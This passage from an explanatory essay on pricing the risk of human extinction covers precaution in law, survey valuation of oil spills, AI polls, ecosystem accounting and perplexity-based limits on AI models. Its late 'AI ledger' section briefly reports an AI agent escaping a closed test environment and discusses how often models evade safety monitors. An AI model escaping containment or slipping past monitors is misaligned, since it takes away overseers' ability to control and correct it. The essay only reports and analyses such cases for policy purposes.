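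Courts have given the argument some support. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must take care where there are plausible signs of danger, even if the evidence is incomplete. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the same principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks properly. European Union courts have gone further, and one required authorities to put public health, safety and the environment before economic interests.

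Other authorities give precaution weaker support. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of international law. Some lawyers think it applies only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that precaution did not shift the burden of proof under a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. A duty on developers to prove their systems safe would therefore need a stronger legal basis. None of these cases concerned AI.

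Even if the argument succeeds, it does not give survival lexical priority. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective measures", and the right to life forbids only arbitrary killing. Druzin and colleagues point out that cost-effectiveness differs from cost-benefit analysis because it means finding the cheapest way to reach a goal, without asking whether the goal is worth the cost, so someone still has to decide how much safety to aim for. The argument better supports a duty on states to investigate the risk and take reasonable care than a duty to adopt any particular rule. The right to life may also support using AI. UNESCO has urged states to use it to improve health and limit outbreaks of disease.

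### When waiting is dangerous too

That possibility is awkward for every priority rule. Suppose a government can allow a powerful AI system now or delay it for ten years, which would cost the world $20 trillion. The system might cause extinction, but it would also help to stop engineered pandemics. These invented figures show the chance of extinction this century:

| Cause of extinction | Allow now | Delay |
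|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Pandemic | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Total | 1.2% | 0.9% |

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the two options tie, just as the three drugs did. They also tie under maximin, because extinction is the worst case for both. A 0.5% limit on total risk rules out both. Opponents of the system and opponents of delay could each appeal to the precautionary principle, which is why Sunstein once warned that a strong version would forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

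Lexical priority with separate scores does give an answer, which is to delay. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also favors delay here, because the difference of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 24 million expected deaths, and preventing them is worth about $257 trillion at EPA's central value. The two methods disagree when the total risks are close. If delay lowered the risk only from 1.2% to 1.1999%, it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, a benefit of about $86 billion. Cost-benefit analysis would then allow the system, while lexical priority would still require the delay, at a cost of $20 trillion.

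Lexical priority also depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of extinction from a pandemic during a delay were 0.9% instead of 0.5%, delay would become the riskier option, and the rule would require the government to allow the system whatever the other consequences. The government must therefore judge which option has the lower total risk of extinction, even when both totals are very uncertain and the difference is tiny, although the rule seemed to avoid impossible valuations.

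When nobody can tell which risk is greater, the ability to change course is a better guide. Bishop counted only the cost of postponing oil production near the condors, because the oil would still be there later. A government that delays AI can likewise lift the delay later, whereas extinction is permanent. This favours waiting when the two risks look similar and there is a good chance of learning more, although the harm from delay is also permanent for people who die without a treatment that AI would have produced.

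## What people say they would pay: survey evidence

Lexical priority is a view about how governments ought to choose. Economists have mainly used surveys to test whether people themselves refuse to trade survival or nature for money. Their best-known survey method is contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a change, such as preventing an oil spill, and ask people what they would pay for it. Economists have argued fiercely about the method since the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when billions of dollars began to depend on it.

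### How the questions work

Some of the damage from an oil spill is easy to price. An analyst can multiply the lost catch by the price of fish, or compare hotel revenues with those of a normal year. But someone in Ohio who will never visit Alaska may still care whether its sea otters are alive, and nothing that person buys shows how much. Economists call the value that person places on the otters passive use value. The wish that humanity should continue after one's own death is the same kind of value, and market prices don't measure it either.

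Researchers can ask people what they would pay in several ways. They can ask an open question, such as "What is the most you would pay?", or name a price and then raise or lower it depending on the answer. Most specialists came to prefer a vote. For example, the interviewer describes a government programme, says that it would cost each household $65 in extra tax, and asks whether the respondent would vote for it. Other respondents, chosen at random, hear a different amount. The share of yes votes at each amount shows how willingness to pay varies across the population.

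People have less reason to exaggerate when they vote on a specific tax than when they answer an open question. They can answer an open question with a huge sum to make a point, knowing they won't have to pay it. But someone who would not pay $65 has no reason to vote for a $65 tax if they think the result might count. Researchers have since turned increasingly to choice experiments, in which people choose between packages that differ in several features, including price. *What have economists learned about valuing nature?* (Parks and Gowdy, 2013) describes these as the new preferred method.

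### The Exxon Valdez and the expert panel

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The state hired a team that included the economist Richard Carson to survey Americans on what they would pay to prevent another spill like it. The team used a 39-page questionnaire and 14 pages of maps and photographs. It estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion in total, compared with an estimate of $4 million for lost recreation in the area. The state shared the result with Exxon, and the two sides settled for roughly $3 billion, including Exxon's cleanup spending.

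Researchers paid by Exxon had meanwhile concluded that the method was unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for future damage claims, asked a panel of experts to judge it. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted the method on strict conditions. They said researchers should interview a random sample of people, preferably face to face, and ask how they would vote on a tax. Researchers should first remind people of similar places that the spill did not damage and of other things the money could buy. They should also let people decline to vote, ask everyone for their reasons, and choose the option that gives the lower estimate whenever the design is in doubt. The panel would reject a survey if many people refused to take part, if they did not understand the task, or if their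 answers depended too little on the size of the damage.

A survey that met these conditions would be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". The panel still expected people to promise more than they would pay. In one study it reviewed, people overstated how many strawberries they would buy, sometimes by as much as 50%. In another, more people said they would give money to protect fish in two Montana rivers than actually gave when asked for cash.

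Later evidence is mixed on whether surveys exaggerate what people would pay. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites a review of experiments in which hypothetical payments were typically 35% higher than real ones. His own team compared 616 survey estimates with values inferred from behaviour, such as what anglers spend on travel to a river, and found that the survey estimates were on average 11% lower. Passive use value can't be inferred from spending in this way. The only similar check is a real ballot, and Carson reports that surveys have predicted the results of the few suitable American ballots well.

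### Do people pay more to save more?

The most famous evidence against contingent valuation came from Exxon's research programme. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta to write down what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The averages usually quoted for the three groups are $80, $78 and $88, or about 4 cents per bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

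Critics concluded that people were offering to pay for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, whatever its size. The same researchers found that people offered no more for a programme covering all oil spills than for one covering only small spills. They also found that answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When people were asked to accept or reject a payment of $1,000 for the oil-spill programme, 34% accepted, but only 3% of those who answered an open question offered that much.

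In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) considered the survey method unfit for either damage claims or cost-benefit analysis. They wanted surveys to pass an adding-up test. What people would pay for one lake, plus what they would pay for a second lake once they had the first, should equal what they would pay for both. They knew of no survey that had passed.

Carson's reply on the birds is persuasive. The questionnaire also told people that the deaths came to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so even an ecologist might have seen little difference between the three. When Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered considerably more for the larger share. Carson had also found 30 tests in which different groups valued a smaller and a larger good, and people offered more for the larger one. In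 two large surveys, on contaminated seabed near Los Angeles and on an Australian conservation zone, people valued the larger good at almost twice as much.

Carson's answer to the adding-up test is weaker. He points out that students fail it even with coffee and pizza, which shows that the inconsistency is not limited to surveys about nature. But an agency that gets two different values for the same lake still has to choose one. And even when people say they would pay more for a larger good, the increase may not be the right size. Carson names small probabilities as one of two areas where survey answers often fail to reflect differences in scale, and any survey on extinction would have to ask about them.

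### The Deepwater Horizon study

After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the US government commissioned a survey that followed most of the panel's advice. Economists spent more than three years developing it, and nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults in their homes, with a response rate of 48%. The interviewers told respondents that another such spill would happen within 15 years unless the government paid for a fully effective prevention programme, funded by a one-time tax on each household. Half the sample heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other half also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles.

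| One-time tax | Yes votes, shorter list of harms | Yes votes, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support falls as the tax rises and is higher for the longer list at every amount, as we would expect if people considered the question carefully. The published averages are $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. Across about 113 million households, the total for the longer list is about $17.2 billion.

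These averages are deliberately low. Someone who votes for a $65 tax might also have paid $100, but the calculation credits them with only $65. For the longer list, 8.9% of people would pay $15 but not $65, another 10.8% would pay $65 but not $135, and so on:

15 × 0.089 + 65 × 0.108 + 135 × 0.034 + 265 × 0.065 + 435 × 0.281 ≈ $152

The last term alone is $122, so four fifths of the value comes from the 28% who would still vote yes at $435. Nobody knows at what price they would vote no. If the researchers had tested no price above $265, the same votes would have given about $105 per household and $11.8 billion in total. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, warn that such continued support at high prices distorts even these cautious estimates. The $17.2 billion is a reasonable minimum, but the survey gives little idea of how much higher the true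 figure might be.

Respondents to the Gulf survey also did not have to think about a small chance of disaster, which is the hardest part of any question about AI. The interviewer told them that the spill would come and that the programme would stop it.

### People who refuse to trade

In the Gulf survey, 42% of people voted against paying even $15 to prevent the longer list of harms. Some presumably thought that preventing the harms was not worth $15 to them, but others may have disliked all taxes, doubted that the programme would work or believed that the oil company should pay. Economists call a refusal for one of these other reasons a protest, and they usually try to identify protests by asking people why they voted no.

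Researchers often discard some survey answers. In the bird experiment, 12% of respondents gave a zero that the researchers accepted as genuine, 8% gave a zero that the researchers classed as a protest, and 17% gave no number. Desvousges and colleagues excluded the last two groups. They mention an earlier survey on a Pennsylvania river with about 19% protest zeros, and one on an oil spill off Washington State whose researchers excluded about 40% of responses. Arrow and Solow's panel worried that after so many exclusions, the remaining respondents might no longer resemble the public.

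The economists Clive Spash and Nick Hanley argued in 1995 that some respondents refuse because they give nature lexical priority, so no sum of money is the right answer for them. A follow-up question could identify these people, but the panel's example codes for sorting the replies, which included "the oil companies should pay" and being bored with the survey, had no category for them.

Both of the usual treatments misrepresent such a person. Counting the refusal as $0 records somebody who might give up almost anything for the birds as caring nothing about them. Dropping the answer assumes that this person would have paid about as much as everyone else. The bird experiment had 855 usable answers and 95 protests. If the 855 averaged $80, counting the protests as zeros would lower the average to $72. If each protester would really have paid $1,000, the true average would be $172.

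Refusals are even harder to handle when the question is about compensation. If one person in a hundred would not accept any sum, no average exists. An analyst can report the median instead, but it would be the same if that person had asked for a few thousand dollars. Analysts also cannot easily tell how firmly people hold such a view, since people who refuse in a survey give up no real money.

### Paying and accepting

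When someone else has caused the damage, researchers should in principle ask how much compensation people would accept. The panel nevertheless told them to ask what people would pay, because respondents tend to exaggerate the compensation they need and because willingness to pay gives a lower figure.

Exaggeration explains only part of the gap. Carson cites John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell's review of many studies, which found similar gaps between the two measures in surveys and in transactions with real money. One psychological explanation is that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Hanemann offered another explanation in 1991, that the gap depends on how well money can replace the good.

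The wellbeing formula used earlier for nature and bought goods shows how this works. Suppose people start with equal amounts of both and stand to lose 40% of nature. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, they would pay up to 40% of their consumption to prevent the loss, or need 50% more consumption to make up for it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they would still pay at most 40%, but they would need 200% more consumption as compensation. If they stood to lose half of nature at this lower elasticity, they would pay up to 50%, and no amount of extra consumption would compensate them.

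The panel's cautious choice is therefore fairly harmless when the loss is a damaged beach with others nearby, but when the thing lost has no substitute, it can put a moderate price on a loss that nobody would accept for any amount of money.

### What people say about AI

Many recent polls have asked about AI and human extinction, and the results depend heavily on the question. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asks people, without mentioning AI, to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. In the United States, 34% named AI. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, asked directly in October 2025 whether AI poses a risk of human extinction, and 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023.

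Agreement is much higher when the question is about priorities. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. It also reports that agreement rose from 93% to 96% among 89 people after a Harvard event on the subject, though they had chosen to attend and so do not represent the public.

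People can call something a priority without giving anything up for it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. In the earlier model, a person with $1 million would pay up to $833,000 to remove a 50% risk of death. Either these voters do not mean a probability that high by "likely", or they expect extinction after their own lifetimes, or they think politicians can do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising them, and jobs and children the most effective.

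Polls show strong support for regulation but rarely mention a cost. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI down by asking people to rate statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" from 1 to 7. It also included an opposing statement, which helps correct for people who agree with everything. But respondents did not have to consider trade-offs such as a higher tax or a later cure for a disease.

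An Australian survey of 933 people came closer to a real trade-off. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, which many adults would not outlive. These respondents may care a great deal about later generations, or they may not have thought much about what they would give up by waiting.

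Half the respondents in the same survey would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Self-interest alone favours the deal for someone with 40 years left, who could expect 59.4 years (0.99 × 60) even if the catastrophe killed everyone at once. Those who refuse may be thinking of their children or of humanity as a whole, they may not believe in the benefits, or they may reject any such bargain on principle. Asking why they refused could separate these groups, much as follow-up questions separate protests from genuine zeros in surveys about nature.

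None of these surveys measures willingness to pay, and there seems to be no published study in which a representative sample votes on a tax to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The figures described as willingness to pay come from calculations. One example is Jones's $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk, which also appears in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a hypothetical planner in an economic model would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

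### Could a survey price the risk of extinction?

A survey about human extinction is possible even though nobody has experienced it. Most people who answered the Exxon Valdez questionnaire, for example, had never seen the Alaskan coast. It also makes sense to ask for a dollar amount, as long as the question is about a small reduction in risk and not compensation for certain extinction.

The harder problem is getting people to accept the numbers in the question. In the Gulf survey, interviewers could show what an actual spill had done. A survey on AI might ask people to suppose that the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1 in 1,000 and that a licensing scheme would halve it. The quarter or so of voters who already think extinction likely would probably not believe the first figure, and others would think the danger imaginary. If people answer using their own probabilities, a high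 average payment may show only that they are pessimistic. Researchers would have to ask respondents what they believed and report results separately by belief.

The survey would also have to pass a stricter test of scale than the one for birds. For tiny risks of death, payments should rise almost in proportion to the risk removed. The person with $1 million in the earlier model would pay about $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and about $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose one group of respondents offered $100 for the smaller reduction and another offered $112 for the larger one, about the same percentage increase as between the two lists of harms in the Gulf. People would have offered more for more safety, but the first group's offer would imply a value of a statistical life of $10 million and the second group's $1.1 million. An agency could justify very different rules depending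 on which value it used.

Even a survey that passed would count only some of the people with something at stake. The Gulf study multiplied its average by the number of American households, but extinction would also affect households in other countries and later generations, who cannot be surveyed. Adding this payment to the value of a statistical life would also double-count respondents' own survival, because they would already have included it in their answers.

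Surveys may be more useful for comparing risks than for finding a single price. EPA lacks the evidence to give extra weight to a risk that would kill everyone together. Researchers could ask one group what they would pay for a programme against an AI catastrophe, and another group what they would pay for a programme that reduces each person's risk of dying in an accident by the same amount. The difference between the two groups' answers would be an estimate of the extra weight people give to the catastrophe, although distrust of governments or AI companies could also affect it.

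The panel made a similar suggestion about oil spills. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, so the panel wanted the government to value a few standard spills carefully and then ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than a standard one. For AI, the standard could be a pandemic programme with a known cost. People who could not name a sensible price for human survival might still be able to say whether they would vote for a tax of the same size to make AI safer.

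## What national accounts record and leave out

Surveys like the one on the Gulf spill are meant to measure the most people would pay for something, including any amount above its market price. National statisticians deliberately leave that extra amount out of their accounts, which record exchange value, the price at which something is or would be traded. Cost-benefit analysis aims to measure welfare value, the full benefit to people. If someone pays £3 for a loaf of bread but would have paid £5, its exchange value is £3 and its welfare value is £5.

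### Why the accounts stop at the price

National accounts record each sale as spending by the buyer and as income for the seller, and the two entries have to match. If a buyer would have paid £5 for a loaf priced at £3, the baker still receives only £3, so the other £2 is nobody's income. Statisticians can also check the £3 against receipts and tax records, but no record shows the £2. To include this extra value, they would need to know how demand for every product changes with its price, and for food or water the total might have no limit.

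The two values can move in opposite directions. Suppose the keenest visitor to a lake would pay £20, the next slightly less, and so on in a straight line until 100,000 people would come if entry were free. If there is room for fewer, the owner charges the price that just fills the lake:

| Room for visitors | Price | Exchange value | Surplus above the price | Welfare value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
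| 100,000 | £0 | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| 75,000 | £5 | £375,000 | £562,500 | £937,500 |
| 50,000 | £10 | £500,000 | £250,000 | £750,000 |
| 10,000 | £18 | £180,000 | £10,000 | £190,000 |

If pollution closes part of the lake's shore and cuts capacity from 75,000 visitors to 50,000, exchange value rises by a third while welfare value falls by a fifth. Welfare value is highest when the lake is free to visit, but its exchange value is then zero.

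Exchange values are still the right choice for comparing the lake with a farm or a shipyard, because the accounts, unlike Costanza's mixed total, value all three by the same method. But exchange values do not measure what people would lose without the lake.

### The United Nations standard of 2021

In March 2021 the United Nations Statistical Commission, which brings together the world's chief statisticians, adopted a manual for adding nature to these books. Its name is the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting: Ecosystem Accounting. According to the United Nations' overview, *Ecosystem Accounting*, the system has five core accounts, and more than 34 countries have used such accounts to inform policy. Invented entries for a country's marshes show what each one contains:

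| Account | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Extent | 9,000 hectares, down from 10,000 |
| Condition | water quality at 0.6 of a healthy marsh, down from 0.8 |
| Services, in physical units | 40 million cubic metres of water cleaned a year |
| Services, in money | £8 million a year |
| Assets, in money | £250 million |

The £8 million comes from a price of 20p per cubic metre. The £250 million is roughly the present value of £8 million a year for a century, discounted at 3%. Nobody actually pays the 20p, so an accountant has to estimate it. The estimate might use what a water company pays for a similar service, the part of a house price that depends on a nearby park, or the cost of replacing the marsh with filters.

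The commission adopted chapters 1 to 7 of the manual, on the physical accounts, as an international statistical standard. The United Nations' *A Historic UN Statistical Commission for the SEEA* describes chapters 8 to 11, on valuation, as "internationally recognized statistical principles and recommendations". A country can therefore follow the standard without publishing monetary values, and countries that do publish them have common guidance on how to calculate them. According to Chow's UN Statistics Division slides, *Adoption of SEEA Ecosystem Accounting as an International Statistical Standard*, the commission also dropped "Experimental" from the title and kept all the chapters in one document.

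There were good reasons to separate physical measurements from monetary values. Surveyors measuring the same wood should agree on its area to within a few hectares, but one economist's valuation of it may be several times another's if one uses timber prices and the other uses the cost of replacing the wood's flood protection. Many statisticians were uneasy about endorsing prices that came from models, and critics outside the profession objected to pricing nature at all. UN decisions of this kind do not normally record which governments objected, and this one is better read as a compromise than as a victory for either camp. Supporters still welcomed it, and Obst and Alfieri, in *Beyond GDP*, called the adoption the first step at UN level towards recognising nature's value in economic planning.

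### What the 2025 accounts changed

In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the manual countries use to calculate GDP, replacing the 2008 version. The new manual counts the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. Suppose a country earns $10 billion from oil and uses up reserves worth $6 billion in doing so. GDP still rises by $10 billion, because it is measured before such costs are subtracted. Leaving aside wear on equipment, net domestic product rises by only $4 billion under the new rules, compared with $10 billion under the old ones.

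This helps with oil, timber and fish, which have owners and prices. It does little for a marsh that protects a city from floods, because the main accounts leave out that service. Other recent decisions did not change the status of the valuation chapters. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting* records that in 2024 the commission endorsed an update of a companion standard on individual resources such as water and energy. The ecosystem manual is the *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2025), which the United Nations issued jointly with the World Bank and four other bodies.

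The new standard for national accounts also recommends showing AI as a separate item within computer software. Statisticians usually value software that a company builds for its own use by adding up what it cost to build. An AI model that cost $1 billion to build would then enter the accounts at about $1 billion, whether or not its developer could reliably shut it down.

### How Britain's total can rise as nature declines

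Britain has published natural-capital accounts for over a decade. The Office for National Statistics valued the country's natural assets at roughly £1.2 trillion for 2019 and, in a later edition, roughly £1.8 trillion for 2022. Part of the increase came from including services that earlier editions had not valued, such as the health benefits of outdoor recreation, rather than from improvements in nature. The accounts also cover oil and gas, so a jump in energy prices can raise the total.

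The statisticians describe their totals as partial. The totals omit much of the value of natural flood protection, and whatever people would pay just to know that a species survives. Like all such accounts, they also omit the value people get from something beyond the price they pay for it. Some changes in the figures would mislead a careless reader. For instance, the value of trees as air filters falls when traffic gets cleaner, because the trees have less pollution to remove.

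A more dangerous error comes from how accountants convert a yearly flow into an asset value. They usually project the flow forward for up to a century, based on recent years. A fishery might have a stock of 500,000 tonnes that will collapse if it falls below 200,000. Boats land 50,000 tonnes a year at a net return of £1,000 a tonne, or £50 million a year. Ten years later the stock has fallen to 250,000 tonnes, but better sonar has kept the catch the same and scarcity elsewhere has raised the net return to £1,400 a tonne.

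| | Year 0 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock | 500,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes |
| Yearly value of the catch | £50 million | £70 million |
| Asset value (100 years at 3%) | £1.6 billion | £2.2 billion |

The asset has gained £600 million in recorded value but may last only a few more seasons. Something similar happened off Newfoundland, where trawlers kept finding dense shoals of cod until shortly before Canada closed the fishery in 1992. If biologists forecast a collapse, a careful accountant would lower the projected catch, which the UN manual allows. But the forecast has to come from the physical accounts, because neither the price nor the catch shows that a collapse is coming.

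### A price for distance from a threshold

The Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler wanted monetary accounts to show when a system was nearing a threshold where it would change for the worse. He proposed treating resilience, the system's distance from that threshold, as an asset with its own price. In 2010, Brian Walker, Mäler and colleagues tried this on the Goulburn-Broken catchment, a farming region in south-east Australia. Farmers there had cleared deep-rooted trees and irrigated the land, which brought salty groundwater closer to the surface. Once the groundwater is within about two metres of the surface, salt moves up into the topsoil and ruins it for most crops. The researchers therefore defined the asset as the depth of soil between the water table and that two-metre line.

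The price of an extra centimetre is the expected loss that it prevents. Let D be the yearly loss after the salt arrives, h the chance each year that it arrives, and r the discount rate. If the damage is permanent and h stays constant, then

expected loss = (D ÷ r) × h ÷ (h + r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that salt would cost a region $60 million a year and the discount rate is 3%.

| Soil left above the water table before the threshold | Yearly chance of crossing it | Expected loss |
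|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 1% | $500 million |
| 1 metre | 2% | $800 million |
| 0.5 metres | 6% | $1,333 million |

If the water table rises from the first row to the second, the region loses $300 million of wealth, or $6 million for each centimetre, even if every farm has a normal harvest that year. The next half-metre reduces wealth by another $533 million. The Australian study's main result was also that a rising water table reduces measured wealth before anyone loses a crop.

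The method requires knowing where the threshold is, how the chance of crossing it depends on the distance to it, what life is worth on either side, and whether people could reverse the change. In the Australian case, engineers could measure the distance in metres by drilling a hole, and soil science had located the threshold. For most ecosystems, researchers know neither the distance nor the threshold. If crossing the threshold means extinction, D is also the loss of everything people value, so pricing resilience still requires putting a value on survival, which is an unsolved problem.

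### Looking for a unit for AI

The practical lesson from ecosystem accounting is to record physical quantities alongside any monetary value. Sales figures alone would not show whether an AI industry's sales had doubled because its products had become more useful or because it had begun to sell systems that nobody could supervise. However, AI has no agreed equivalent to the hectares and tonnes that ecosystem accountants start with.

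Lawmakers first tried to decide which models to regulate by computing power, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that most such laws assumed progress would keep coming from larger training runs, although companies were already turning to other methods. That warning has held up. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

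OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different unit in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each piece of text, let p be the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Then

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

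A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

OpenAI also published its own scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these must be losses, which are on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the models gave to the right continuation rose from about 37% to 45%. With that modest-looking change, OpenAI's models went from conversing fluently to producing new results on open problems in mathematics.

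Pachocki wanted labs to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it. Whether a limit is a good way to decide is a separate question from whether perplexity measures the right thing.

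### What perplexity misses

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the loss depends only on pretraining. To show how much this leaves out, he set OpenAI's figures beside Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Faisal gives the numbers:

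| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss and very different abilities. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds the same mismatch between loss and ability over a longer period, with OpenAI's loss hardly changing in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

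Kaplan also thought the loss figure was too easy to manipulate, since a lab can make it look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example. A model that never expects the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one. Its loss on that text is −ln 0, which is infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but could miss a subtler one.

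A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because it can teach a model to pursue goals its developers did not intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also worries that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Larsen and colleagues share this worry because progress a company has discovered but not used could leak, or cause a sudden jump when the limit is lifted.

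Kaplan's figures are a decisive reason not to use the loss alone, but a weaker reason not to record it. Area has the same fault, since a hectare of dying marsh counts as much as a healthy one, and ecosystem accountants dealt with that by adding a condition account. Larsen and colleagues reach a similar view about AI. They would accept even a simple perplexity limit, with an outside party to judge compliance, but would prefer to use it alongside other measures.

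Comparisons between companies need more work. Each lab now measures the loss on its own text and in its own units, so an outsider can compare the shapes of two labs' curves but not their heights. Pachocki himself listed this among the difficulties. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test documents. That seems right, as long as the labs don't train on them.

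### What an AI ledger could contain

Kaplan's alternative is already something like a set of physical accounts. Besides the loss, he would track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs, because some of the most capable models never reach the public. A government could add counts of incidents. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. An official ledger could record both the escape and the pause.

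Several measures are better than one, partly because they can disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. A regulator who tracked only the fourth would have missed that evidence.

The closest counterpart to the Australian water table is the test of whether models can evade monitors. Suppose monitors catch 99% of the forbidden actions that testers provoke one year and 95% the next. The catch rate has fallen only slightly, but the share that gets through has risen from 1% to 5%. That rise indicates that the threshold is closer, though nobody knows where it lies or whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. The ledger would also omit systems that a company kept secret and damage that depended more on the victims' defences than on the model.

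It would not give an appraiser a value either. For air pollution, researchers have linked the concentration of fine particles to deaths, so an agency can convert a measured concentration into expected deaths and then into money. No one has established such a link for AI, so an agency cannot convert a fall of 0.02 in a model's loss into a change in the chance of extinction. But if the share of forbidden actions that monitors miss has risen fivefold since the last appraisal, the agency has a reason to stop using the old probability, even before it can calculate a new one.

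## Economic models of how much to spend on AI risk

No one has measured how AI systems affect the chance of extinction, so economists who ask how much to spend on safety have to assume both that chance and how much spending would lower it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't take the comparison further, since there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount for Covid.

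### Giving up consumption to lower the risk

In his model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the rest of the person's life is worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where u is wellbeing from consumption and β discounts the future. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of safety costs exactly as much wellbeing as it saves, which economists call the first-order condition:

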